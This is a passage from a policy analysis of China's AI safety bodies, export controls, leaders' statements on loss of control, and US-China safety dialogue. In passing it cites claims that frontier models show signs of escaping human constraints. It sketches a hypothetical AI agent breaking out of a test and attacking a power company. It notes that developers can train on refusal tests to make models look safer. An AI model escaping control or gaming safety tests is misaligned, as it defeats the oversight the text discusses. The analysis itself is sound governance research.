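A commerce ministry spokesperson gave safety as the first reason for the AI controls, saying that non-state actors could use AI-made malware against critical infrastructure and that China wanted to keep AI under human control. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presented the controls as part of China's competition with Washington. The rest of the list supports this interpretation, because the same announcement would ban exports of advanced solar cell technology, which has no obvious connection to AI safety. The malware items fit the ministry's explanation better, because they are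 among the first Chinese legal provisions aimed at a dangerous AI ability rather than at what a model says.

Their effect would depend on whether a general-purpose model that can write malware counts as malware technology. If it does, the ban could cover many of the coding models that CAICT tested. If the ban covers only purpose-built attack tools, most of the dangerous models would still be allowed under the automatic license for open-source releases.

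A state media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The government thus has a checkpoint just before an open release, which it did not clearly have when Kimi K3 came out. So far companies must report business information, mainly the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price. Adding safety test results to this list would be simple and would bring China much closer to requiring developers to test models before release.

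China also uses its export controls for diplomacy. Xinhua reported that the commerce ministry would make exports easier when WAICO members need the technology for capacity building, shared technology or common rules. A month earlier, Framework 3.0 had listed other countries' export controls among the risks to AI supply chains.

Washington has used export law more forcefully. In June 2026 an American restriction forced a two-week halt to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, after which the company received limited permission to release Mythos 5, according to *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026). CAISI cannot stop a launch, but other parts of the American government evidently can disrupt one. In the week before Fortune (2026) wrote about the restriction, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a popular platform for switching between models, all came from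 Chinese companies. This gives Beijing a reason to be gentle with its own developers.

American law has no equivalent tool for open weights. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the government rescinded it two days before it was due to take effect. An American company would have no general federal duty to test a model as capable as Kimi K3 for catastrophic risk before publishing it. By the end of 2026, China therefore had slightly more legal control over open weights than the United States did, and both had less than the EU.

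### After the weights are public

A regulator still has some options once people have downloaded a model. In China, it could:

- tell Chinese platforms to stop hosting the weights;
- refuse approval to public services built on the model, or make them add guardrails;
- require cloud companies to watch for misuse by customers who run it;
- warn users and tell them how to run the model more safely;
- punish people who use it for crimes.

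The authorities tried some of this in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that anyone could already install. The industry ministry's vulnerability database warned about some versions on 5 February. The national cybersecurity emergency team followed in mid-March and later wrote separate advice for ordinary users, businesses, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the agent, while the AI Industry Alliance focused on the cloud companies that hosted it. The response was fairly quick and practical, but it depended on users wanting to protect themselves, and someone who downloads a model to attack others will ignore the advice.

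A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing the weights of the largest models changes little, because hardly anyone has the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China. This is partly true. At four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up about 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which rules out most hobbyists. But a foreign intelligence service or a well-funded criminal group could rent the hardware. Smaller models also catch up. Z.ai, for example, has released the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, roughly a ninth as many as K3.

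The CAC cannot control copies of open models outside China. Liao and Zhang point out that China lacks adequate ways even to track how open models spread. If testers found six months after a release that a model could help design a pathogen, the developer could publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but anyone who wanted to design a pathogen would have good reason to keep the old one.

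## Why did Beijing back these bodies?

A wish for influence explains most of what China has built abroad, above all WAICO. Chinese leaders also seem more worried about AI than they used to be. Xi Jinping warned the Politburo about technology slipping out of control months before he warned foreigners. The Western retreat probably made China's offer more attractive, but it did not start any of this.

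"Beijing" is shorthand for people with different aims. Professors at Tsinghua pushed for CnAISDA, an official of the economic planning agency vouched for it, and diplomats signed up WAICO's members. The reasons for backing CnAISDA may therefore differ from those for backing WAICO.

### What Chinese leaders have said about risk

Chinese officials were talking about control of AI well before any Western retreat. In July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that humanity must keep the ability to "press the stop button", according to MIRI. A year later the Party's Third Plenum set a goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, which Singer and colleagues consider the Party's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety up to then. Plenum decisions instruct Chinese officials, so the wording was probably not chosen to impress foreigners. But leaders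 worried only about jobs and privacy could have set the same goal.

The Politburo held a study session on AI on 25 April 2025, its first on the subject since 2018. Xi warned of "unprecedented risks" and called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Only one of the six paragraphs summarizing his speech is mainly about risk. Most of the others concern chips, software, data, talent and how to "win superiority" in AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* called the session a strong signal of the leadership's attention to both development and safety, but noted that its main themes were not new.

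The next relevant session, on 30 January 2026, was about "future industries" in general. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, gave the lecture, so the Politburo heard from someone with a professional interest in AI safety, though on a different subject. In the official summary, which appears in CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials only to guard against "related risks" (相关风险). Four months later the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, printed the full speech, which Huanqiu republished. In it, Xi named the risks as technology getting out of control (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data.

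The best evidence that the concern is real is that officials left Xi's phrase out of the summary that foreign analysts read the next day. If he had used it mainly for its effect abroad, they would have included it. The evidence is limited because Xi was talking about new technologies of every kind, and governance came last among his five points.

Xi's warnings about AI grew stronger during the year. In late January he told officials that AI must not "spiral out of control", according to The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026). On 8 July he described AI to Chinese scientists as an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong".

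### What "loss of control" means in Chinese

Nine days later, Xi gave the opening speech at WAIC. Readers can compare the key phrases in the bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026).

| Chinese | Official English | Closer reading |
|---|---|---|
| 防范失控的措施越要及时完善 | "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" | The faster AI advances, the more promptly safeguards against loss of control must improve |
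| 内生和衍生风险 | "inherent and secondary risks" | Risks that arise inside the technology, and risks that follow from its use |
| 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下 | "ensure that AI is always under human control" | The same |
| 安全可控 | "secure and controllable" | "Safe" or "secure", and controllable |

*Shikong* (失控), the word for loss of control, is an everyday term that can also describe a skidding car, and it doesn't specify who loses control or how. Xi could have meant a model that resists shutdown, a hacking tool that spreads, or an industry that regulators can no longer keep up with. The sentence about keeping AI under human control makes the last reading less likely, since it concerns the technology itself.

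The English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs keeps the sentence about human control but omits the one about loss of control, the phrase that specialists found most interesting. The omission seems unlikely to have been part of a campaign to reassure foreigners, and the ministry probably did not consider the sentence central to the speech.

In a DigiChina forum, Rebecca Arcesati calls the speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, although The Star's report suggests he made a similar point in January. She doubts that Chinese leaders share the international AI safety community's worries, mainly those about alignment. She sees the word "inherent" as one hint that they might, because it could refer to flaws in how models are designed.

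Xinhua had used the same two terms two days before the speech. Its reporter gave hallucination and the "black box" problem (nobody can fully explain how a model reaches its answer) as examples of inherent risks, and misuse and laws that lag behind the technology as examples of secondary risks. If Xi meant the same, he was concerned about unreliable and opaque models, which goes beyond censorship but falls well short of concern about models that scheme. The article is only a clue to what Xi meant, because it came out before he spoke.

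Arcesati also points to an essay published in the Party's theory journal the day before the speech. It suggests a broader idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgment and power as they rely more on machines. A leader worried about this would want officials and citizens to keep making their own decisions, and would give lower priority to testing whether a model deceives its evaluators.

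### The *Qiushi* essay

Arcesati's doubt was reasonable in July, but an essay in the 16 November issue of *Qiushi* weakens it. The author, writing as Qing Yuan, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The author also gave a fair summary of alignment risk, saying that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that this could even threaten human survival.

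Some Chinese readers take the phrase 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In AI safety debates, an intelligence explosion means AI improving itself faster and faster. An earlier passage in the essay favors this stronger reading, because the author writes there that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution. The warning about goals would be just as serious if the phrase only meant rapid progress.

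The same post quotes Matt Sheehan, who calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post also cautions that the essay may express only the journal's view and that the author does not call for slowing down. *Qiushi*'s editors were at least comfortable with the passage, since on 27 November the journal's website ran the essay's description of the risks as a separate article, with the sentence about human survival intact.

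The essay's remedies are much milder than its diagnosis. Because rival powers do not trust each other, it proposes starting with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. It also calls for open-source tools to detect risks and trace software flaws, and for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but it does not say what those lines are, and its proposals give developers no rule for when to stop.

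The essay also served a diplomatic purpose. The author accused "individual countries", plainly meaning the United States, of forming exclusive clubs outside the UN and imposing export controls, and said this was holding up joint risk assessment and talks on military AI. The journal issue appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, after which Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. The timing would have suited Chinese negotiators, although an article in a Chinese-language Party journal is an indirect way to prepare for a summit.

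### The case against real concern

Official priorities are the main reason to doubt that concern about catastrophe drove Beijing's decisions. The clearest example is CAICT's ranking of loss of control as a "medium-low" priority. It ranked data leaks by chatbots higher, at medium priority, because they are likely and the technology is mature, according to AI Safety in China. Ranking risks by likelihood and technological maturity is defensible, but it will nearly always put an unprecedented catastrophe below minor problems that are already familiar.

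CAICT made its ranking a year ago on the assumption that loss of control was unlikely soon. The *Qiushi* author contradicts that assumption and claims that models already show signs of escaping constraints. CAICT has since added loss of control to its benchmark. The leadership may have changed its view in the same way, but no comparable official ranking from late 2026 is available to confirm this.

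China Media Project instead questions what Chinese institutions mean when they promise safety. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the industry's safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the regulator's standards that put political content first. The researcher Alex Colville concludes that the companies' pledge probably had the same priorities. His argument is persuasive for 2025 but weaker for the texts of 2026, because a warning about AI developing its own goals and threatening human survival is hard to read as a warning about political content.

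Leaders have also repeatedly called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but have not made these a duty for developers. All three measures appear in the Politburo summary of April 2025, in both of Xi's 2026 speeches quoted above and in the *Qiushi* essay. The Party repeats a policy to tell officials that it is settled, and some measures have followed. But nineteen months after the April session, developers still had no known duty to test for catastrophic risk. A proposal by Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, to let the State Council suspend dangerous AI development had not been adopted.

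The companies have not received an obvious signal to slow down either. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Chinese leaders were as alarmed about an intelligence explosion as the *Qiushi* author, self-improvement research would be a natural place to intervene.

Experts have more freedom to call for slower AI development. In a January interview with People's Daily (2026), Zeng Yi said he would rather slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than rush humanity into a danger it could not recover from. He added that current training methods based on human feedback would probably not work for a superintelligence. The Party's main newspaper did not have to publish this, and doing so gave the idea of slowing down some legitimacy. But Zeng was giving his own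 opinion, and Xi called for both speed and stability in his July speech.

### Influence over rules and markets

WAICO is easiest to explain as a bid for influence. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) writes that China used to gain influence mainly by exporting equipment, such as Huawei's 5G networks and facial recognition systems, and the technical standards that came with it. Now it also tries to shape the norms and institutions that govern technology. Basu compares this to the way the United States built an internet order that reflected its values and benefited its companies.

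On this account, WAICO is a place for friendly governments to reach agreement before negotiations at the UN. China already had practice at this through the group of friends for AI capacity building, which it chairs with Zambia, now a WAICO member. The 2024 UN resolution came from a core of some eighty countries and UN bodies in that group.

Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 sees WAICO as one of several parallel institutions that China leads. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), he argues that WAICO can matter without replacing existing forums, because an organization that trains officials, sets standards and brings governments together can gradually change what they regard as normal. He notes that China prefers forums where only states decide to ones like the Internet Governance Forum, where companies and civil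 society groups also take part. WAICO's rules on observers fit that preference.

Veronika Blablová, writing in the same collection, describes WAICO as a container for projects that China was already running with individual countries, and thinks it may be a mistake to start by reading it as a norm-setting body. She expects China to gain a wider range of partners, a standing group of supporters for its positions at the UN, and new channels for Chinese AI. She also expects norms to spread along with the models and infrastructure that countries adopt, whereas Basu looks for influence in declarations and institutions. If she is right, a health ministry's choice of model will affect norms more than the terms of WAICO's founding agreement.

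That makes the commercial motive important. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, describes open weights as a strategy to make Chinese systems the world's default and push down American rivals' prices. Kendra Schaefer, in the DigiChina forum, calls the popularity of Chinese open-source tools a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Xinhua's July article presents similar facts more favorably, citing the Financial Times on DoorDash, Siemens and Airbnb turning to Chinese models.

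But market power doesn't fully explain the strategy. As García Herrero points out, nobody can charge much for a model that anyone may download, so Chinese laboratories win users without earning much profit. If the state's aim was to build national champions that make money abroad, open weights were a strange choice. They make more sense as a way to gain users and political goodwill, leaving profits for later or for companies that sell chips and cloud services.

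Basu's main reservation, in May 2026, was that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institution. That is now partly out of date, because many of them signed its founding agreement two months later. But joining requires little of a government, and Basu's broader point still holds: governments can use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without adopting the Chinese view of the state. Schaefer said in July that she would not be convinced until a wider range of countries signed up. The members that have joined since have not broadened the range much.

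Seeking influence over developing countries is also a poor explanation for why Chinese leaders talk about loss of control. Most WAICO members want computing power, skills and affordable models. Telling them that frontier AI might escape human control doesn't help sell Chinese models and might put some buyers off.

Xiaomeng Lu argues in the DigiChina forum that when Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and regulate only their applications. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, a country that wants to lead has to show that it shares other people's fears. She cites as an example the more than 200 prominent researchers and former heads of state who called for binding red lines on AI in 2025. These people and the governments that listen to them are a different audience from WAICO's members.

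The order of topics in Xi's speeches gives Lu's argument some support. Safety was the second of his four points at WAIC, where foreign leaders were present. It appeared in the fifth of six paragraphs in the summary of the April 2025 Politburo session, and governance came last of five points in January 2026. The sessions had different subjects, and concern may have grown by July. Still, Xi gave safety more prominence in front of foreigners, though he had already mentioned loss of control to domestic audiences.

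Expert advice can also combine the two motives. Zhou Hui, who wants a legal "safety valve" against superintelligence, also argues that regulating AI will help China influence global rules. A government white paper on arms control, published in November 2025, seems to have been the first central government policy document to highlight the danger of combining AI with chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. AI Safety in China suggests that the government may have chosen this subject because China had just co-hosted a workshop on it with the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The subject gave the government a chance to advertise China's role while addressing a real danger.

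### Public goods and fairness

China says it is providing something the world needs and others will not share. At WAIC, Xi described China as a provider of "international public goods" and said AI should be a symphony, not one country's solo. He warned against creating a "new historical injustice" in which poorer countries miss out on AI, as many did on earlier industrial revolutions. The *Qiushi* article supports this with World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), the notes to a Tsinghua podcast, presents WAICO as a stronger voice for poorer countries.

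Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Open weights come fairly close, because a clinic in Laos can run a model without taking it from anyone else. Training places do not qualify, because there are only 5,000 of them. Safety knowledge fits the definition well, because once someone publishes a good test for dangerous abilities, every country can use it. Xue Lan, one of CnAISDA's leaders, led the drafting of a 2024 paper that described AI safety as a global public good.

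The government's list of contributions, by contrast, emphasizes access. Xi named a UN resolution on capacity building, a capacity-building plan, an initiative on applying AI across the economy, and WAICO, all four of which are mostly about access. This matches what most WAICO members ask for, and a government can fairly decide that a country without reliable computing needs access first. But it means the fairness argument supports China's development work much better than its safety work.

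Johanna Costigan of DigiChina thinks China's offer will probably appeal to the many countries without a frontier laboratory. She is less sure that Beijing would keep its promises of equality and diversity when they conflict with its politics. Her example is Taiwan, which is building a language model with its own government data, traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities. Beijing is unlikely to welcome this model as a contribution to global cultural diversity.

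China could be acting out of both generosity and self-interest, since cheap models can improve a country's schools and also tie it to Chinese suppliers. Its choice of institution is harder to explain by fairness alone. China could have put the same money and training places into UN programs, where developing countries already have a majority, but it founded an organization headquartered in Shanghai instead.

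### Did the West leave an opening?

The next table sets the Chinese steps beside the Western ones. Those in the right-hand column are mostly American.

| Date | China | Western governments |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | Xi proposes the Global AI Governance Initiative; China signs the Bletchley declaration | Britain and the United States announce the first safety institutes |
| June–September 2024 | Experts call for a Chinese institute; the Third Plenum backs AI safety supervision; Zeng Yi shows the UN a slide about a Chinese network | No retreat yet |
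| November 2024 | Xi agrees with Joe Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons | The international network of institutes launches |
| January 2025 | Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warns at Davos against reckless competition in AI | Trump revokes the duty to report safety tests |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA launches in Paris | JD Vance plays down safety; Britain renames its institute |
| April–June 2025 | The Politburo studies AI | The US institute becomes CAISI |
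| July 2025 | The Action Plan; Li Qiang proposes WAICO | The US AI Action Plan |
| November 2025–January 2026 | Xi promotes WAICO at the APEC summit and warns the Politburo about loss of control | The network drops "safety" from its name; Trump orders withdrawal from 66 organizations |
| May–June 2026 | China opens an AI dialogue with the United States | Washington expands voluntary testing before release |
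| July 2026 | Xi speaks at WAIC; 29 countries found WAICO | Washington sends only working-level officials to the UN dialogue |
| September–November 2026 | TC260 publishes Framework 3.0; *Qiushi* warns about human survival | American developers sign a voluntary accord at the White House |

Zeng showed his slide two months before the American election, so the retreat cannot explain why Chinese experts wanted an institute. The retreat also doesn't explain why China chose developing countries as its audience, because China was already working with them on AI at the UN while Biden was president.

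It is harder to judge whether the launch was timed as a response to Washington. CnAISDA's founders could not have been responding to Vance, who spoke on the day of the launch. They knew that Trump had revoked Biden's order three weeks earlier, and Ding gave his warning in Davos the day after the revocation. But the Paris summit gathered the governments behind the other institutes, so it was an obvious place to introduce a Chinese one. The founders would have had the same reason to choose it if Kamala Harris had won.

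WAICO is more likely to have been a response to the US retreat. Between 2023 and July 2025, China went from supporting UN talks on an AI institution to proposing its own organization. The US AI Action Plan came out too late to have caused that proposal, but Washington had changed direction six months earlier. Basu thinks the American reversal reinforced China's diplomatic rise. China might have founded its own organization anyway, as it did with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank during Barack Obama's presidency, when the United States was not in retreat.

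The evidence is mixed on whether the American retreat explains WAICO's scale. The United States had paid for cyber diplomacy and training in poorer countries, and its retreat left a gap that Chinese companies, academics and state-linked organizations are filling, according to Basu. But Western safety institutes had never done much for most of WAICO's members. If China had mainly been exploiting the retreat from safety, it would have made more effort to win over Canada, Japan or South Korea, which had lost an American partner in safety diplomacy.

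Blablová describes a second opening for Beijing, created when American policy became hard to predict in 2026. She cites short-lived export licenses for Anthropic's models and new reviews before release. A government deciding whose AI to build on may find China steadier, even if it considers American models safer. This opening doesn't depend on Washington dropping safety, so it would help explain WAICO's appeal in July 2026, when Washington was testing more models than it had a year earlier.

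China's interest in safety also grew during 2026 as the United States expanded its testing. Xi's warnings became more explicit, and the *Qiushi* essay followed in November. This suggests that Western neglect was not driving China's interest, but Washington resumed testing without returning to global diplomacy, so the evidence is imperfect. More likely, both governments were reacting to the same models. Two days before Xi's speech, Xinhua reported that Anthropic's Mythos could find large numbers of unknown flaws in mainstream software and develop ways to attack them, which could alarm officials in either country whether or not they had a theory of alignment.

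### Telling the explanations apart

Much of what China has done fits all three explanations. A government would launch an institute at a summit whether it was worried about AI's dangers, wanted attention or saw a leadership role unfilled. The same goes for signing declarations, calling for a larger UN role and inviting developing countries to Shanghai. Even competent model testing fits all three, because it reveals dangers at home and earns respect abroad.

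The following observations would separate the explanations better.

| Observation | What it would favor | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders discuss loss of control without a foreign audience | Concern | Seen in January 2026 |
| Chinese developers must test for catastrophic risk, even if this delays open releases | Concern | No known requirement |
| China gives outsiders test results that embarrass a Chinese developer | Concern | No known official case |
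| WAICO members adopt Chinese positions and vote for them together at the UN | Influence | Too early to tell |
| WAICO's training and procurement consistently favor Chinese suppliers | Influence over markets | Too early to tell |
| China loses interest in safety diplomacy once Washington returns to it | An opening left by the West | Untested |

Lu's argument makes some of these harder to use as evidence of motive. If Chinese leaders must address shared fears to be credible, a wish for influence could lead them to act as though they were concerned, and might eventually produce the same rules that real concern would. Lu leaves open whether the new posture is strategic or opportunistic.

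A compulsory test for catastrophic risk would therefore be the most informative of the six. It would take up Chinese companies' time and money, and WAICO's members, who mostly want cheaper models soon, would give Beijing little diplomatic credit for it.

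## Can foreign institutes and researchers work with the Chinese bodies?

Foreign researchers already work with Chinese AI safety bodies, mostly by holding meetings, signing joint statements and using each other's published tools. Joint tests of models are rare. In 2026 the US and China agreed on a government dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, but by early December neither had explained how the channel would work. If Western testing capacity disappeared, Chinese bodies could replace some of the research and some of the testing of released models, but very little of the testing that American models now get before release.

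### Scientists and scholars

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which Andrew Yao helped found, have mainly produced statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. The dialogues also produced the Shanghai Consensus in 2025 and the London warning about cyberattacks in April 2026. These statements are not binding, but they show that senior Chinese and Western scientists can agree on fairly specific dangers.

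Chinese scientists also contributed to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio. For the first full edition, in January 2025, Zeng Yi sat on the expert panel as China's nominee and Yao was a senior adviser. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading think tank in Beijing's foreign policy circles, cited the report in May 2026 to argue that managing the risks of general-purpose AI had become a global issue.

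The longest-running channel is an unofficial one between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Fu Ying and the retired US general John Allen started it, and the two sides held 11 rounds between October 2019 and January 2025, according to Brookings (2025). Xiao and Zhu report in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the two sides agreed on definitions of 25 terms but still differed on how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence. Shared definitions matter because two governments cannot usefully promise to limit "autonomous" weapons if they mean different things by the word. The talks also continued through the worst periods in US-China relations, unlike official talks on AI.

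Singapore has gone further by working with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. This is one of the few practical links between a Chinese tester and members of the international network of institutes, which includes Singapore but not China. Britain's contacts are looser. British delegates attended CnAISDA's closed-door dialogue in July 2026, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the British institute's free testing software, which did not require an agreement with Britain. There is no public sign of an agreement on joint testing.

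Chinese organizations have little trouble attracting prominent foreigners. AI Safety in China reported in August 2026 that Bengio, the American scholar Alondra Nelson and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, joined Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai to discuss open weights and self-improving AI.

### The government dialogue

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A former Biden official quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing was at first unwilling to talk, but changed its mind after realizing that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that it had little to lose by talking. Six months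 after Geneva, Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and then the official discussions of AI risk stopped.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in mid-May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. The first session took place in September, about four months after the agreement, during a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

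Putting AI on the trade agenda helps because trade negotiators meet often and have access to their leaders. But neither the US Treasury nor the Chinese commerce ministry tests models. The arrangement also makes it easy for either side to trade AI safety against tariffs or chips, or to drop it when a trade dispute flares up. China's foreign ministry seems not to be in charge. In October, a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet, and the ministry's spokeswoman said to ask the responsible Chinese department, Wallstreetcn reported.

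Xi's state visit to Washington in late September produced the main agreement so far. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. The two governments established a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, planned another exchange for November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese version uses "AI". Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel. As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

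Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would bring the dialogue close to the work of safety institutes for the first time. However, Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

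Nine days later the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese summary of the meeting does not mention military AI. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, which is close to what he said at WAIC in July. The two accounts don't contradict each other, but treating the military understanding as a settled agreement is risky when only one side has described it. By late November, neither government had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

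It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its promised November session separately from the summit. The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What stands in the way

Because China is not in the international network, its testers miss the joint exercises in which members work out why their results differ. They can read the network's published guidance but do not help write it. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues expected other difficulties with the United States in particular: the uncertain future of the American center, an administration more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, and hawkish attitudes in both countries. The US government has since become more interested in the risks, but the other two difficulties remain.

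The US Entity List affects the Beijing Academy most directly. American organizations need a license to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The rules generally don't cover published research, and they don't forbid a conversation at a conference. But an American researcher who wants to share unpublished test software has to find out whether that requires a license, and many universities and companies will probably decide the collaboration isn't worth the legal risk.

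Some of the caution about sharing tests is justified. A good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains detailed questions and correct answers, which could help an attacker. Sharing a test can also help the other side build more capable models, because developers can train on the questions and use the techniques for drawing out a model's best performance. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests are less sensitive because they reveal little about how to carry out an attack, though a developer that trains on the questions can make its model look safer than it is.

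Political control limits what foreigners can learn from Chinese testers. CAICT already leaves out most model names, so a foreign partner might share its own findings in full and get only averages in return. The American center's reported pause in publication causes a similar problem for Chinese partners.

Some Chinese scholars and state media doubt American motives. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on incidents, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States defines alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models or the movement of researchers. The former US diplomat Jay Kimmel says Chinese state media have accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

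American policy gives Chinese officials some reason for suspicion. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. After the summit, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. This may be sensible security policy, but it makes it harder to persuade Chinese officials that a safety test has no other purpose.

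### What the two sides could share

The table lists kinds of safety work, roughly from the easiest to share to the hardest.

| Work | What each side has to reveal | Main difficulty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on safeguards | Papers and software | Some findings also help people defeat safeguards | Both sides publish a good deal |
| Incident warnings | A short account of what went wrong | Admitting a failure to a rival | US-China channel agreed; no public rules for using it |
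| Test standards | Methods, without models or results | Deciding who writes them and which risks they cover | CAICT has invited others to pool methods |
| Joint tests | Some test questions and detailed results | Dangerous material and techniques that improve models | Singapore's work with the Beijing Academy |
| Mutual recognition of results | Enough evidence to trust the other side's testers | Giving up a test of one's own | Proposed in China's 2025 Action Plan |
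| Unreleased models | The model, or a connection to it | Trade secrets and spying | No known case between the United States and China |

Incident warnings are politically harder than research but could prevent more harm in a crisis. Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent breaks out of a test and starts attacking computers at an American power company. American officials would see an attack coming from China, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua's security center warns that governments could mistake such a malfunction for a deliberate attack. A prompt message from China with the time, the targets and a way to recognize the agent's traffic would help the Americans stop it and give them a reason not to retaliate. China would not have to reveal how the model works.

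The message would help only if officials on both sides already knew whom to call and had people on duty who understood AI. They would also have to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis begins. The joint or parallel exercises Xiao proposes would be a good way to build that habit, because they would quickly show whether anyone responds to a call.

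Parallel tests could avoid many of the problems of joint ones. An American and a Chinese institute could each run the same public test on the same open-weight model and compare scores, without giving each other models or secret test questions. If one found that the model resisted 90% of malicious requests and the other found 60%, they could look for the cause in their settings or scoring. Both would learn something about testing, and it would be a sensible first step towards recognizing each other's results, which requires much more trust.

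### Could Chinese testers replace Western ones?

The Shanghai AI Laboratory has some of the skills needed to check an American developer's model for biological dangers before launch. If the American center closed, the laboratory could do this work in its place only if it had access to the model, the developer's trust, legal permission and methods that others accept.

The laboratory might not need the model's weights. Concordia AI tested DeepSeek's model through an API, and an American developer could offer similar access. But thorough tests for dangerous knowledge often use a version of the model with some safeguards removed, because refusals can hide that knowledge. An American company would be very reluctant to give this version to a laboratory backed by the Chinese government.

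Trust would be harder to establish than access. The test would produce a list of the model's dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, perhaps weeks before anyone could fix them. Even if every scientist in Shanghai behaved well, the developer would have to assume that the Chinese state could obtain the list. Alibaba or ByteDance would have the same worry about the American center, which has moved closer to the White House.

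The laboratory would have no legal standing in the United States, so it would depend on a contract with the developer. The US government could probably block such a contract, since it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. If the laboratory warned of something alarming, the developer could ignore it more easily than a warning from its own government.

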